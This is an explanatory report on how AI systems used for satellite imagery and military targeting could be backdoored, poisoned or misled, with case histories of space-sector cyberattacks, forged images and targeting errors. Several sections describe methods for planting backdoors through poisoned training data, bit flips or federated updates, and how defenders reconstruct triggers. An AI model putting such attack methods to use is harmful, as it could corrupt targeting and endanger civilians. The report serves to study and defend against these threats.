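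Specialised checks try to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the model. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that most were built for models that give one label per image. Those checks don't transfer to detectors, which report many objects at once, but researchers have begun to develop checks for detectors.

### ESA's Trojan Horse Hunt

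From May to August 2025, ESA ran the Trojan Horse Hunt, a public competition to find hidden triggers in models that forecast telemetry, the measurements a satellite sends down about its own condition. The competition tested how well outsiders could find backdoors in a type of model that ESA is considering for its operations, but these models do not analyze images or recognize targets.

*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers built the models. They took 14 years of data from three telemetry channels of an ESA mission, averaged over ten-minute steps, and trained a clean model to read 400 steps (nearly three days) and predict the next 400. Then they fine-tuned copies of it on data they had poisoned by adding a short pattern, such as a wave or a pulse, at regular intervals. They poisoned only a thirtieth of the dataset.

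Each copy had its own trigger, except for one control that had none, which made 45 models in all. When the trigger T appeared in the input X, the poisoned model repeated it in the forecast:

poisoned forecast for (X + T) ≈ clean forecast for X + T

Without the trigger, the poisoned and clean models made almost identical forecasts. Planting a backdoor didn't always work, though, and the organisers discarded some triggers because they couldn't get the model to react to them strongly enough.

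An attacker could poison a forecasting model by altering telemetry in transit or on a server, as Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues noted in *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025). Operators have to retrain these models regularly, which would give an attacker repeated opportunities. The organisers of the Trojan Horse Hunt competition feared that false forecasts could repeatedly send a satellite into safe mode, in which it shuts down everything non-essential, but the competition didn't test this scenario on a spacecraft.

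Teams had to reconstruct the triggers without seeing the poisoned data. Each trigger consisted of 225 values, 75 for each channel. For each value, the scoring program divided the team's error by the trigger's range, capped the result at 1, and then took the average:

error = (1/225) × Σ min(|true value − guessed value| / range, 1)

A perfect reconstruction scores 0. The final ranking used 30 of the 45 models.

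| Entry | Average error |
|---|---|
| A guess of zero for every value | 0.173 |
| The organisers' own method | 0.150 |
| Third place | 0.057 |
| Second place | 0.051 |
| First place | 0.044 |

The all-zero guess did fairly well because many triggers affected only one channel, which left the other two at zero. Half of the 217 teams beat that guess and about a third beat the organisers' method, many by reusing code that one team had published. The best few reconstructions were close to the real triggers, and the top three teams correctly reported no trigger for the control.

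The teams had advantages that a real inspector might lack. They knew how long the triggers were and that the models would repeat them, and they had the clean model for comparison. The winner, a competitor in Switzerland, first tried 35 simple shapes and refined the best one. He then fed his guess to the model and used the change in the forecast as his next guess. This works only because the model copies the trigger into its output. It would not work on a detector that labels a bus "missile launcher" when it sees a yellow square, because the label doesn't reveal the square. Even with these advantages, the winning program took 13 hours to process the 45 models.

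### Changing the stored weights

An attacker can replace the finished model file with a backdoored version instead of tampering with its training. This requires access to the command link, the satellite's own computer, or the ground computer that stores the model, and it fails if the satellite accepts only files with a valid signature. If the swap happens after testing, the tests won't reveal the backdoor because they were run on the original model.

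With less access, an attacker might still be able to flip single bits in the satellite's memory. The effect depends heavily on which bit is flipped. Many onboard models store each weight as an eight-bit number between −128 and 127. The number 5, for example, is 00000101. Flipping the last bit changes it to 4, while flipping the first changes it to −123. Some weights also matter far more than others. In one image classifier, *SANAI* (2026) found that the potential damage was concentrated in 1% of the weights.

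Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, searched for the most damaging bits to flip by calculating how each one affected the loss. In a classifier with 93 million bits, flipping 13 chosen bits reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while flipping 100 random bits reduced it by less than 1%.

A model with 0.1% accuracy is useless, so its operator would soon notice. Making a model report a false target requires a subtler change, which may also be possible. According to *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026), other researchers have planted a backdoor by flipping a single bit.

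Many of these attacks rely on Rowhammer, in which a program accesses one row of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The attacker needs a program running on the same computer as the model, such as an application hosted on the satellite. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the attacker can't fully control how many bits flip or where. *ROBBIN* (2026) adds that published attacks often work on only one device, because unwanted flips can ruin the model on another.

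An attacker would struggle to rehearse on memory chips already in orbit, and no one seems to have publicly tested Rowhammer on a satellite. An intruder with full rights over the computer wouldn't need Rowhammer, since they could overwrite the model file.

Radiation also flips bits in orbit. Lange and colleagues cite a recorder on NASA's Orbview-2 mission that had more than 200 flips a day. To test how such faults affect a model, they flipped random bits in their cloud detectors on a ground computer, one at a time, 19,800 times in all. Most flips had a negligible effect. The worst were in the exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its size, where one flip turned 12.38 into about 53 billion. Radiation can also flip several bits at once. In the simulations in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026), about a third of particle strikes are set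 to flip a run of neighbouring bits.

*ESupNNet* (2026) warns that such faults can make an Earth-observation model misidentify objects. Radiation causes them at random, so they aren't aimed at a particular label or location. In the classifier that Rakin and colleagues attacked, a random flip would have had about one chance in seven million of hitting one of the 13 bits they targeted, although flips in other bits can also do damage. A flipped bit looks the same to an investigator whether radiation or an attacker caused it.

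### Training in orbit

A model that never changes will become less accurate as conditions on the ground change. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Satellite Intelligence*, cite growing vegetation and retreating snow as examples. Uploading new weights takes up scarce radio time, so some teams are trying to train models aboard the satellite instead.

In *Learning in Orbit*, Lupu, Grauer and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model aboard a small satellite with an NVIDIA Jetson computer. The satellite photographed the Moon with a thermal camera, and people on the ground marked the Moon's outline in 40 of the images. In August 2025, the satellite trained the model on these images for about 13 minutes. The team sent up only 172 kilobytes of labels, while a full set of model weights would have taken 6.5 megabytes. The trained model scored above 0.9 on a scale where 1 means that its outlines match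 the human ones exactly.

The satellite then used the model to turn towards the Moon. In early attempts it swung back and forth past the Moon, partly because the team had accidentally set it to turn twice as far as it should. In the last two attempts, it tracked the Moon steadily. A mistake in the model or its settings can therefore change where such a satellite points, as well as what it reports.

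The small dataset suggests how little an attacker might have to change, though nobody attacked this satellite. The team trained the model on 30 images, 75% of the total, so one false label would have corrupted 3.3% of the training data. That is well above the 0.9% in *CIS-BA*, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The attacker would need access to the labels on the ground or during upload to the satellite. Nobody on the ground can inspect the resulting model unless the satellite sends down its new weights.

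Lupu and colleagues found no corrupted files and no signs of radiation damage after about a year in orbit. But the computer's storage drive had been on for only about 45 hours in that time, so this is weak evidence about a satellite that runs its model all day.

### One model for a whole constellation

Satellites can also train a model together through federated learning. Each satellite trains a copy on its own images and sends only the changes in its weights to a coordinator, which may be another satellite. In the simplest version, the coordinator averages the changes and sends the updated model back to everyone:

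new weights = old weights + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Here n is the number of satellites and each Δ is one satellite's changes. This saves radio time because the images stay on the satellites, but the coordinator can't check the images that produced a change.

If 100 satellites take part, an attacker who controls one of them can multiply its changes by 100 to cancel out the averaging. When the model is almost finished, the honest satellites send only small changes, so the attacker's version largely replaces the common model. The survey *On-Orbit Space AI* (2026) cites such attacks as evidence that one malicious participant can plant a hidden behaviour without an apparent loss of accuracy. A coordinator can reject suspiciously large changes, but an attacker may get around this by sending smaller ones over many rounds.

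*FractalNet-Based Heterogeneous Federated Learning for Orbital Edge Intelligence in Satellite Mega-Constellations* (Puppala, Sinha and Sinha, 2026) describes a simulation of 540 satellites that learned to detect wildfires from synthetic images. The 450 satellites in low orbit trained only the first three of the model's ten layers, which pick out simple features such as hot spots. The 30 in high orbit had more powerful computers and trained all ten. A compromised high-orbit satellite could therefore corrupt the early layers that every satellite uses.

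When the attacker controlled a tenth of the high-orbit satellites, attacks succeeded 37% to 44% of the time with six existing training methods and 11% of the time with the team's own method, which compares the satellites' updates layer by layer and gives less weight to suspicious ones. The method also caught 94% of the updates that simulated radiation had corrupted. These results come from a simulation of a wildfire detector. No published experiment seems to have tested whether one compromised satellite could make the others report a false target chosen by the attacker.

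## What attacks have been recorded, and did any corrupt targeting?

Poirier (2026), in *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, counted 407 cyber operations against companies and agencies in the space sector in 2025, using hundreds of Telegram channels, cybercrime forums and other public sources. None of them hit a satellite in orbit, according to Maldonado (2026), in *407 ciberataques al sector espacial, ninguno contra un satélite* ("407 cyberattacks on the space sector, none against a satellite").

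An attacker can corrupt targeting without reaching orbit, because most military image analysis happens on the ground. In recent years, attackers have deleted data, wiped modems and forged satellite images. None of these attacks appears to have given a commander a false target, though that kind of attack would also be the hardest for outsiders to detect.

### Why the counts differ

Counts of attacks vary widely, mostly because people count different things. Kaspersky ICS CERT counts slightly more than a hundred in public sources between 1957 and the early 2020s. It says researchers disagree over whether to include jamming, spoofing and eavesdropping, and that some sources count thousands or tens of thousands a year.

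Poirier, the ETH Zurich researcher, counts any cyber operation against an organisation in the space sector, including a flood of traffic that takes a rocket maker's website offline without reaching its rockets. She also studies a period in which hacktivists, who hack for a political cause, announce their attacks on Telegram. Telegram didn't exist for most of the years that Kaspersky covers.

In Via Satellite's *Trawling Hacker Forums Uncovers Crucial Information on Space Cyber Attacks*, she describes 124 operations connected with the war in Ukraine. Her study of the Gaza war lists 237, The Jerusalem Post reports, and 72 of those date from June 2025, when Israel and Iran fought for 12 days. In a 2025 column for Via Satellite, she counted 67 claimed operations in the 12-day war. Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) gives her figure for the war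 that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026.

| Count | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly over 100 | Attacks on space systems | 1957 to the early 2020s |
| 124 | Operations connected with the war in Ukraine, apart from the Viasat attack | February 2022 to September 2024 |
| 237 | Operations connected with the Gaza war | October 2023 to July 2025 |
| 67 | Operations that hackers claimed during the Israel-Iran war | Under 15 days in June 2025 |
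| 407 | All operations against the space sector | 2025 |
| At least 25 | Operations connected with the 2026 Iran war | 28 February to 30 April 2026 |

Poirier's figures overlap, so adding them would count some attacks twice. The Gaza study's start date is also uncertain. Youboox's *Cyber warfare in space* (2025), a copy of a Euronews article, gives it as January 2023, nine months before the war began.

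The 400% in Via Satellite's *Space Sector Faces 400% Surge in Cyberattacks Amid Iran War, Experts Say* (2026) comes from one company's description of its operating tempo, not from a count of attacks. Norm Laudermilch, head of information security at the American satellite imagery company Vantor, said in June 2026 that Vantor was operating "at a tempo about 400% above where we were before the war", which is five times the earlier level. The article doesn't define the activity, which could mean attempted logins, alerts or hours of work.

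Poirier counted 25 visible attacks in 62 days, or about one every two and a half days, down from more than four a day in June 2025. Her count and Vantor's could both be right, since Vantor can see attempts on its own network that hackers never announce. Poirier thinks 25 is an undercount, and that the attacks of 2026 were fewer but more sophisticated, with state hackers behind more of them.

Ordinary crime adds to the larger totals. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not Just Spies and Saboteurs* reports that commercial satellite operators face cybercrime constantly. A company that logged every attempt would soon have thousands. Erin Miller, who directs the space industry's information-sharing centre, spoke of 100 attacks a week on American infrastructure that relies on space systems. That would be about 5,200 a year, but the infrastructure may be a power grid or a port that merely uses satellites.

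### Websites, offices and unproven claims

Of the 124 operations connected with Ukraine, 76% (about 94) hit the websites, login portals and office computers of space companies and agencies. Another 10% hit users' equipment, such as modems and satellite phones, 3% hit software suppliers, and 2% (two or three operations) hit the ground segment. Poirier identified none against a satellite in orbit.

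Most of these attacks were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic until it stops responding and could not have changed an image. They made up 65% of the attacks in the Ukraine study and 71% in the Gaza study, or about 168 of the 237. Intrusions are a greater threat to images because someone inside an office network may find a way to the data centre. They made up 11% of the attacks in the Ukraine study, or about 14, and 3% in the Gaza study, or about seven.

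Poirier learned of many of these attacks from the attackers, who have reasons to exaggerate. She checked some denial-of-service claims from June 2025 with check-host, a public tool that tests whether a website is reachable. The results supported the claims of the group Mr.Hamza, which attacked the websites of Israeli, British and American space companies 23 times. But some of the earliest supposed attacks of that war coincided with a large Google outage that took many unrelated sites offline, so an unreachable site was weak evidence of an attack.

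More serious claims were harder to check. The group GhostSec said it had hacked ten Israeli military satellite terminals but didn't explain how. Another group published screenshots of what looked like code for GPS-guided Israeli missiles, but Poirier couldn't tell whether they were genuine. Some hackers also repackage old leaks as new ones.

Weak attacks can still help a more capable intruder. Poirier points out that a flood of traffic, or a false claim that a company has to investigate, can occupy the staff who would otherwise notice someone moving through another part of the network.

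### Viasat

The best-known cyberattack on a satellite system came at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The American company Viasat provided internet access through the KA-SAT satellite to users including Ukraine's armed forces. Soon after 03:00 UTC on 24 February 2022, hours before Russian tanks crossed the border, tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and central Europe went offline, according to CSIS's *Extending the Battlespace to Space*. The World Economic Forum's *Why cyber resilience in space is essential for economic security* (2025) puts the number at more than 40,000.

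The attackers attacked customers' modems rather than the satellite. Viasat later said that they entered the network through a misconfigured remote-access system and reached the part that manages the modems. From there they sent commands that overwrote data in the modems' memory, so the modems could no longer connect.

The attack's military purpose was to cut Ukrainian communications when they were most needed. Poirier's *Hacking the Cosmos* (2024) attributes the attack to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and states that it prevented Ukrainian forces from using satellite communications to respond to the invasion. Two days later, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked Elon Musk for Starlink terminals. Ukraine received more than 50,000 over the next three years.

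Much of the damage fell on civilians outside Ukraine, because the armed forces shared a commercial network with households and businesses across Europe. Civilians in several countries lost internet access. The German manufacturer Enercon lost the satellite link it used to monitor and control about 5,800 wind turbines remotely. The turbines kept producing electricity, although CSIS writes that the attack knocked them out.

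The Viasat cyberattack is a clear case of an attack on space infrastructure whose effects spread far beyond the military user. It disabled modems, which their owners noticed at once, but it did not falsify any data. An attacker who can rewrite a modem's memory could in principle make it alter the data passing through, unless the sender had encrypted or signed the data. That would be closer to what the IISL working group feared, but much harder to do to a message whose format the attacker has never seen.

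No later operation in Poirier's Ukraine study resembled it. She found no other use of software that wipes equipment in this way, and no truly joint operation that combined a cyberattack on a space system with forces on land.

### Thirteen countries, and a missile

Germany is the newest of the 13 countries in the Secure World Foundation's 2026 survey of counterspace weapons, which covers events up to 28 February 2026. Germany published a military space spending plan in September 2025 and its first space security strategy that November, and it may soon have several ways to attack satellites, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises*. The United States, Russia and China have the largest arsenals.

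The foundation finds that armed forces use only non-destructive means in current wars. The survey's chapter on cyberattacks records major breaches of ESA's computer systems. Such breaches may expose documents and passwords, but they aren't breaches of a spacecraft.

Besides the spoofing of Starlink terminals, the survey finds that jamming in Iran has increased greatly. Breaking Defense quotes the report as finding that Iran can persistently interfere with commercial satellite signals, but it is hard to establish whether it can do the same to military signals.

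Interference with satellite navigation continued in the Gulf after the war began. Kratos' *Threat briefing year in review 2026 space threat assessment* (2026) relays a report that it affected more than 1,000 vessels within 24 hours. Such interference could mislead users of an imaging satellite without affecting the satellite itself. Maritime surveillance often compares the ships in an image with ships' broadcast positions, and treats a ship without a matching broadcast as possibly hiding. If spoofing shifts the broadcast positions, an innocent tanker can look suspicious even though the detector has labelled it correctly.

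On 9 March 2026, nine days after the survey's cut-off, a Hezbollah missile destroyed ground stations in Israel that belonged to the satellite operator SES. Hezbollah's reason was that the Israeli military used the site, though most of its customers, perhaps all, were civilian. Israel destroyed the Iranian Space Research Centre in Tehran during the same war. Nobody destroyed a satellite, but ground stations are part of a space system, so whether these strikes contradict the finding about non-destructive means depends on the definition.

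Poirier concludes that physical strikes remain the most effective way to disrupt space services. Laudermilch similarly argues that someone who wants to disable a car would put a knife in the tyre rather than hack its computer. Both arguments are about disabling a system, not deceiving the people who rely on it.

### What hackers reached in the 2026 Iran war

Some attacks in the 2026 war came closer to the computers that hold satellite images. On 5 March, a Telegram channel called Cyberban News claimed that the Iranian group Mobir had broken into the Emirati companies Space42, Bayanat, Thuraya and Yahsat, copied information about their satellites' design, and deleted more than 500 terabytes of data. The stated reason was that the companies worked with Israel.

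Poirier at first thought the claim was exaggerated. Two days later, the channel released a screen recording that showed Mobir deleting Space42's data, which she treats as some evidence for the claim. The security company FalconFeeds links both the group and the channel to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

Space42 operates radar imaging satellites and analyses imagery with AI, so an intruder there might alter an image or a label. Someone with permission to delete a file can often change it too. However, the recording only shows files being deleted, and it isn't clear whether they were satellite images or office documents. A group that had secretly changed an image would have kept quiet about it rather than film its attack for the victim to see.

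Mobir later claimed attacks on the UAE Space Agency and on the Saudi operator Arabsat, whose satellite network it said it had disrupted. Poirier couldn't establish whether either attack had happened. Other hackers flooded the Saudi National Geospatial Platform and the Bahrain Space Agency with traffic.

Attackers also targeted people who work with satellite images. A group called Handala, which has links to Iran's intelligence ministry, published names and photographs of people it said were staff of Unit 9900, the part of Israeli military intelligence that analyses maps and imagery. If the list is genuine, an attacker could use it to choose recipients for convincing phishing messages. Another Iranian group sent aerospace companies malicious emails about the Abu Dhabi Space Debate, a real annual conference.

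In every attack that Poirier identified in this war, the intruders entered through the ground segment or an organisation's office systems. Satellites in orbit appeared unaffected.

### Forged satellite images

A forger can also fake a satellite image without breaking into any system. On 30 July 2026, Google added its AI image generator, Nano Banana 2, to Google Earth. A user could zoom in on a place, type a description, and get a picture based on the real imagery. Google's announcement, *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (Horowitz, 2026), suggested imagining a community garden on an empty lot.

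The Next Web's *Google pulls its Earth AI image tool one day after launch* reports that researchers immediately used the tool to generate images of nuclear sites, bomb craters and columns of refugees at real coordinates. Google withdrew it on 31 July and promised stronger guardrails, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery*. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) reports that Google said the images carried a watermark and never appeared to other users in the main Google Earth.

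The "Nano Banana 2 incident" therefore mostly demonstrated how easy forgery had become. Forgers had already used fake satellite images during the Iran war. The CyberWire's *AI, misinformation, and the future of cybersecurity* describes a BBC investigation that found such images among AI-generated material about the war, which together had millions of views. When people asked chatbots to check some of the fakes, the chatbots confidently identified them as real.

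These forgeries rely on the trust people placed in satellite images when few could fake them convincingly. Jake Godin, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, says in Michigan Public's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) that such imagery has been a reliable way to verify events "because it's hard to fake".

A headquarters with its own satellites, or a contract with an imagery company, is probably hard to deceive with forged pictures, because its pictures arrive through a known channel and it can order a new one of the same place. A militia or small army that collects images from social media has less protection. Even a well-equipped staff may look at a site because of a forged picture, but looking would usually expose the forgery.

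The opposite mistake, dismissing real material as false, may be easier to cause. The CyberWire notes that the spread of fakes has also led people to do this. A commander who doubts a genuine image of families sheltering in a building could approve a strike on that building. However, The CyberWire describes confusion among the public and gives no example of a military decision based on a forgery.

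### The closest cases to a planted target

Attackers have replaced content delivered by satellite, but in television broadcasts rather than targeting data. In April 1986 John MacDougall, an engineer at a Florida transmitting station, pointed a powerful antenna at the satellite carrying the American channel HBO and put his own message over a film. Kaspersky ICS CERT recounts that HBO's engineer tried to overpower his signal, then gave up for fear of damaging the satellite. On 19 June 2025, during the Israel-Iran war, viewers of Iranian state television saw footage calling for an uprising. The broadcaster blamed Israeli interference with its satellite signal.

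The method would be hard to use against an observation satellite. A television satellite rebroadcasts the strongest signal it receives, so a louder transmitter can take over the programme. An observation satellite makes its own images, so to replace an image, an attacker would have to imitate the satellite's signal to the ground station or break into a computer that handles the images. Viewers also knew at once that something was wrong, and a deception about targets would fail if it were noticed that quickly.

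CSIS reports that intense GPS jamming in Ukraine has reduced the accuracy of several Western weapons, including HIMARS rockets, Excalibur artillery shells and JDAM guided bombs, and has made them veer off course and miss. The error arose in the weapons' navigation, as it does when a drone has its own position wrong, so better image recognition would not prevent it.

The June 2025 war is the closest thing to a real-world test. Hackers were claiming more than four operations a day against the space sector while Israel was using satellites to choose what to strike. Avi Berger, who heads the Israeli defence ministry's space programme office, said that the satellites collected tens of millions of square kilometres of imagery over 12 days and that "targets were built in real time". Poirier's Gaza study, which includes those weeks, found that the cyber operations had "little to no impact" on military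 operations. But most of the hackers she studied were activists, and she found no evidence that Israeli state units or Hamas had directly attacked the space sector. The war is therefore weak evidence of what a capable state could do to another state's imagery.

### How much secrecy weakens the record

States rarely announce their operations, and victims rarely report them. Viasat said that attackers had targeted it several more times after February 2022, but Poirier's search of public sources found only attacks that flooded its websites with traffic. Ukraine hacked Dozor-Teleport, a Russian satellite communications company, in 2023, but confirmation came only in 2025, according to Via Satellite's *10 Defining Moments in Cybersecurity and Space in 2025* (2026). Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation said at the CSIS panel that information about events in space "gets classified very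 quickly".

Some attacks are much easier to keep secret than others. Hacktivists want publicity, and the loss of 40,000 modems is impossible to conceal, but a planted false target works only while nobody notices that it is false. Afterwards, the attacker would want to protect the method, and the army that struck the wrong building might never learn why its information was wrong, or might prefer not to say.

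A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose someone begins with a 20% belief that an attacker has planted a false target at least once, and thinks such a case would have had one chance in five of becoming public. If none has come out, the belief should fall only to about 17%:

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 0.17

Now suppose the event is the hijacking of a large satellite, which the operator would notice and outsiders might track, and that it would have had an 80% chance of becoming public. The same lack of public reports would then lower a 20% belief that it had happened to about 5%. (The percentages are invented to show the contrast.) The public record is therefore fairly good evidence that hackers are not regularly seizing satellites, but poor evidence about whether they are quietly changing images.

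Satellites record little that would show whether they have been attacked. Poirier told Via Satellite that researchers can't tell whether they see no attacks on board because there are none or because they have no data. The US Department of Homeland Security has published research to support threat detection on spacecraft, which may eventually settle that question. Onboard detection would not reveal that someone had altered an image in a data centre after the satellite sent it down.

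## How could a false target lead to civilian deaths?

A false target can lead to deaths only if an armed force believes it is real and attacks it. Staff usually find an object, locate it on a map, identify it, nominate it as a target, review the nomination, and then engage (attack) it. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega list slightly different steps (find, fix, target, engage and assess) in much the same order. Staff have a chance to catch the error at each step before the attack.

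### What software does at each step

Suppose an intruder makes a satellite report that a bus in a small town is a missile launcher.

Software already does much of the work of finding targets. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that machine learning had helped to identify them. According to Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, this was the first time the US military had acknowledged using machine learning in this way for individual strikes. An analyst who opened the picture of the bus at this point would notice the mistake, unless the intruder had changed the picture as well.

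Software also works out the location, which the analyst can compare with a map. To identify the object, staff look for other evidence. American forces do this largely with the Maven Smart System, a program made by Palantir. In the Iran war, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A second sensor can stop the error at this stage. A drone overhead would show that the supposed launcher is a bus, and a real launcher's crew may use radios that can be intercepted.

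An officer then nominates the object as a target. Maven can suggest targets and help rank them, and language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise documents for it, as Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Accounts differ on how directly Claude contributes to targeting. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets, but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The two reports may differ mainly in when they count a point of interest as a target.

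The review is most thorough for targets chosen in advance. Albergotti describes a list of targets that the United States has compiled over decades. Central Command maintains the list and military lawyers examine it, partly because the law requires attackers to verify their targets. People check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel.

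Maven identifies the unit best placed to attack and proposes a direction of approach and munitions. A pilot or drone operator with a camera may still recognise that the target is a bus and hold fire, but this is generally not possible with a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates.

A bus mistaken for a mobile launcher would probably get little review. A building can stay on a target list for years, but a launcher may drive away within minutes, so staff who believe they have found one have to decide quickly. Albergotti reports that the military's AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, which also leave the least time for checking.

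### How many false alarms get past a reviewer

The value of a detector's alarm depends heavily on how rare real targets are. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. It finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900 vehicles, so it gives 90 true alarms and 99 false ones. It is right about almost 99% of the vehicles, yet more than half of its alarms are false. (Pelican-4's 80% accuracy came from a picture of an airport, where aircraft are common.)

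Now suppose an attacker raises the false-alarm rate to 3%, which gives 297 false alarms. A person reviews every alarm before it goes any further. The number that gets through is

false targets approved = 9,900 × false-alarm rate × (1 − share of false alarms rejected)

The table compares a reviewer who rejects 95% of the false alarms with one who rejects 80%. Both approve all 90 real launchers.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Approved if the reviewer rejects 95% | Approved if the reviewer rejects 80% |
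|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 5 (5% of all approved targets) | 20 (18%) |
| 3% | 297 | 15 (14%) | 59 (40%) |

The attack triples the number of false targets that get through, and the weaker reviewer quadruples it. Together they raise the number from about 5 to 59.

More alarms may weaken the review. A team with 40 working hours can spend nearly 13 minutes on each of 189 alarms, but only about six on each of 387. With half the time per alarm, reviewers will probably reject fewer false ones. However, a sudden doubling of alarms is easy to notice, and the staff might stop using the detector.

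An attacker could avoid attention by planting a single false target. The reviewer's 95% figure is an average over ordinary mistakes, such as fuel trucks that look vaguely like launchers, so it would be a poor guide to a false target that an attacker had chosen to look real.

### Undue trust in a machine's advice

Reviewers who trust the detector too much will reject fewer of its errors. Psychologists call this automation bias. People overlook things the machine doesn't flag, and they follow its wrong recommendations even when they have evidence against them.

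In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated cockpit and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed it was wrong.

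A reviewer who did no better than those students would reject only 35% of false alarms, so 193 of the 297 in the calculation above would get through. That number is only an illustration, because monitoring gauges is a different job from studying satellite images, but it suggests how much the result depends on the reviewer.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, studied a task closer to target identification. Participants in a simulated drone mission briefly saw a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to say which group one of the pictures belonged to and whether to fire a missile. A robot gave random advice, and participants could change their answer. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their decision in more than half of cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, which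 is no better than chance.

The participants weren't trained analysts, and they had to rely on memory because the pictures disappeared quickly. An analyst can usually keep an image open and zoom in. But the experiment still resembles a hurried review of a blurred object, in which the reviewer is unsure and the software presents its answer as certain.

Experience with AI may help people avoid overtrusting it, though perhaps not at first. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off as knowledge increased. A short course on a new targeting system could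 therefore leave officers too confident in it.

### Sunlight that looked like missiles

The best-known false target from a satellite occurred without anyone interfering with the system. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

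Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew the system was new and had been rushed into service. Ground radars, which could detect missiles only later in their flight, did not confirm the attack. The satellite's sensors had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines. Petrov later told *The Washington Post* that his decision was at best a "50-50" guess.

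The error was stopped because Petrov asked whether the warning made sense and because there was a second kind of sensor that didn't depend on the satellite. Neither guaranteed the outcome. Another officer might have passed the warning on, though Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide what to do with it.

Bratu and Azcárate Ortega imagine a modern version in which an AI system processes satellite images of a disputed border in real time. Unusual weather causes a strange reflection in the imagery, which the algorithm classifies as a large troop incursion. The system is set to respond within seconds of detecting a threat, so it raises its alert status and prompts immediate defensive preparations. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega add that an adversary could deliberately cause a similar false alarm by manipulating the data.

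The danger in this scenario comes largely from the response time. The imaginary system allows only seconds, compared with the minutes Petrov had, which leaves no time to wait for another satellite or telephone a border post. But the scenario ends with defensive preparations, before anyone has fired. For people to die, the other side would have to mistake those preparations for the start of an attack and respond with force. A false alarm about troops is also easier to check than one about missiles in flight, because troops that have really crossed a border can still be observed an hour later.

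In another of their scenarios, a generative AI system analyses satellite images and communications. It malfunctions and produces false satellite positions. A military unit relies on them and moves an important satellite. The move breaks a link to an early-warning system and delays the detection of a real missile launch. Civilians under the missile's path would have less time to reach shelter, even though no one had mistaken them for a target.

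### Accurate bombs, wrong building

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three Chinese journalists and injured at least 20 people. The bombs landed where they were aimed, but the planners had misidentified the building.

CIA director George Tenet explained the error to a congressional committee that July. The agency had wanted to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement office and knew its street address. An officer estimated the building's location by comparing house numbers on nearby streets, an unreliable method. The actual headquarters was about 300 metres away.

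The review should have caught this. Staff checked the location against databases of places that aircraft must not hit, but none of the databases showed the embassy in the right place, although it had moved there in 1996. Satellite images showed nothing that identified the building as an embassy. One intelligence officer did suspect that it was the wrong building and telephoned colleagues about it, but his doubts didn't stop the strike. (China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.)

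Checking several databases was no safeguard in this case because they all had the same gap. An intruder who wanted to pass off a civilian building as a military one would benefit from such a gap, or could try to create one by deleting an entry from a list of protected sites. Neither would require a fake image or access to a satellite.

### The school in Minab

The deadliest known targeting error of the 2026 Iran war also came from old information. On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes three strikes on the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, but the second strike hit that room.

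Reported death tolls vary. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a figure of 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths.

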